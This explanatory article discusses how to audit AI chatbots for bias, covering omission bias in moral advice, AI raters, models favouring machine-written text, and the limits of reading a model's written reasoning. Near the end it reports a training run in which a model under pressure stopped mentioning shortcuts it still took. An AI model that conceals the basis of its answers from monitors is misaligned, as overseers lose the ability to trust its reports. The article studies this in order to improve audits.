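In an earlier test by NPR and NewsGuard, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots failed less often than search results did, so these findings don't show that people would be better off with a search engine. However, the test judged the two by different standards. A chatbot could fail by repeating a false claim or not challenging it, while a search engine failed when the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

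Audits that count bias together with other faults can make bias look more common than it is. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that four chatbots failed "on accuracy, bias, or source selection" in 90% of their answers about elections. Nearly 36% of the answers contained a factual error. Some of those errors may have been random, so the 90% figure doesn't show how often the chatbots were biased, or in which direction.

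### Giving people and models the same test

Giving people the same test as a model can show whether the model has picked up a human bias, exaggerated it or acquired a new one. People and models seem to share status quo bias. Samuelson and Zeckhauser showed in 1988 that people are more likely to choose an option if it is presented as the status quo. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) repeats one of their experiments with AI models, which had to divide money between automobile safety and another use. All the models showed considerable status quo bias, though GPT-4o showed less than the others.

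*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting, was stronger in models than in people. Dolan (2025) describes the experiments in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*. In the first, four models and 285 Americans considered 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report unethical practices. The models recommended inaction more often than the human participants did, even when acting would have helped more people.

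The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. Suppose an employee discovers that her boss is falsifying safety records. The table shows how each bias would affect a model's answers to two versions of her question.

| | "Should I report him?" | "Should I keep quiet?" |
|---|---|---|
| Omission bias | No | Yes |
| Bias towards "no" | No | No |

An employee who asked only the first question couldn't tell the two biases apart and would see neither. A second experiment, with 474 people, used logically equivalent rewordings of the dilemmas. The models again showed both biases, while people's answers stayed fairly stable. A third experiment found the same with everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

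The fourth experiment suggests that these biases came from chatbot training. The version of Llama 3.1 that its developer had trained as a chatbot showed both biases, but the version without that training did not. Maier argues that asking people to rate a model's answers, a common part of such training, is not enough to detect these biases. Someone who rates one reply at a time can judge whether "no" is good advice for this employee, but not whether the model would also have said "no" to the opposite question.

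One model's biases do not always predict another's. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports answers to the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Asked 1,000 times whether to pull the lever, GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time and o1-mini, another OpenAI model, 99.2% of the time. The models in Cheung and colleagues' first experiment are also old now, so newer ones need their own tests.

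Comparisons with people are especially useful when there is no right answer. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two products, scientific papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models might have preferred the machine-written descriptions because they were better, so the researchers also asked people to choose, without telling them who had written each description. The table shows the results for descriptions by GPT-4.

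| | People chose the machine-written version | Models chose the machine-written version |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 36% | 89% |
| Scientific papers | 61% | 78% |
| Films | 58% | 70% |

People also preferred the machine-written descriptions of papers and films, so quality may explain some of the models' preference. Quality can't easily explain the result for products, because people usually preferred the human-written descriptions. But only 13 people took part, six for each type of item, and the models were older, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. With descriptions by GPT-3.5, the gap for films disappeared.

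People's choices are a reasonable standard for a shopping assistant, which is supposed to find what its customers would like, but a worse one for moral advice, because the people may be biased too. A model with fewer human biases isn't necessarily a better adviser, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. For example, a coin toss has no status quo bias but is a bad way to choose a medical treatment.

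### When AI systems rate the answers

Rating thousands of answers would take people a long time, so auditors often use AI systems as raters. If the rater shares the chatbot's slant, the chatbot will look neutral to it, just as it would to a person with the same slant.

How much a rater's bias matters depends on what the audit measures. Suppose ChatGPT's answers to a Republican have a true average slant of −0.4 without memory and −0.3 with it, but the rater wrongly thinks that −0.4 is neutral. The rater will score the answers 0 and +0.1. The audit will correctly measure the effect of memory as 0.1, but it will wrongly show that ChatGPT has no slant without memory. The Princeton team's main results are about differences, so a constant bias in the judges would not change them.

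The results might be unreliable if the judges have a bias that depends on the feature being tested, in this case memory. For example, an answer with memory might mention that the user works on an oil rig, and a judge that associates oil workers with Republicans might rate the whole answer as more Republican. The judges were not told which answers had used memory, but they could sometimes have inferred it.

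A similar problem would arise if an AI rater that prefers machine-written text compared a chatbot's advice with a doctor's. The rater might give the chatbot higher marks for its style.

Models may also prefer whichever item comes first. Laurito and colleagues showed each pair in both orders to offset this, but the results can still understate a model's preference for machine-written text. In their example, a model picks the first item 80% of the time regardless of content, and picks the machine-written one in 90% of the remaining cases. Over both orders, it chooses the machine-written item 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, which an auditor would see as only a slight preference.

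Using raters from two companies, as the Princeton team did, helps only to the extent that the raters' mistakes have different causes. Human raters also have biases, as the pro-Israeli and pro-Arab students showed when they watched the same news.

Auditors can test the rater too. For example, they could take a balanced account of a tax proposal and delete the best argument for the proposal. A good rater should score the edited version as less favourable to the proposal. Auditors don't need to know exactly where neutral is for this test, only which way the edit moved the text. They could also include edits that leave the balance unchanged, to measure how often the rater reports a shift when there is none.

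An AI rater has less room for bias when its task is simpler. In the status quo study, an AI only had to sort answers into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. To make a mistake, the AI would have to misread a fairly plain recommendation, whereas judging partisan slant requires an opinion about what a fair answer would contain.

### Reading a model's reasoning

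Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but an auditor may not find the cause of a bias there, because the reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer. In the Mount Sinai experiment, for instance, models often did not mention the drug advertisements that were changing their recommendations.

Training can make such omissions more common. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any released model. The run put pressure on the model's written reasoning, and the model came to mention its shortcuts much less often, even though its solutions showed more signs of them. In a comparable run without that pressure, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the decline.

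Taking shortcuts is different from political or racial bias, but the same thing could happen with these biases. If a company penalised a model for mentioning a job applicant's race in its reasoning, the model might stop mentioning race but still be influenced by it. An auditor who read only the reasoning would then conclude that the training had worked.

Researchers can also use interpretability tools to examine a model's internal activity, and some of these tools translate that activity into text. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic is putting more effort into this work because models do more of their thinking without writing it down as they become more capable. People who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning may therefore catch fewer problems. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at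 solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. A translation of a model's internal activity can be wrong or incomplete. Even an accurate one may show only that the model has registered some fact about the user, not that the fact changed the answer.

These tools could still help auditors decide what to test. A question has far too many features to vary them all, and an auditor who doesn't think to test religion will miss a religious bias. If a model's internal activity suggests that it has inferred a user's religion, an auditor can change only the clues to that religion in the question and see whether the advice changes.
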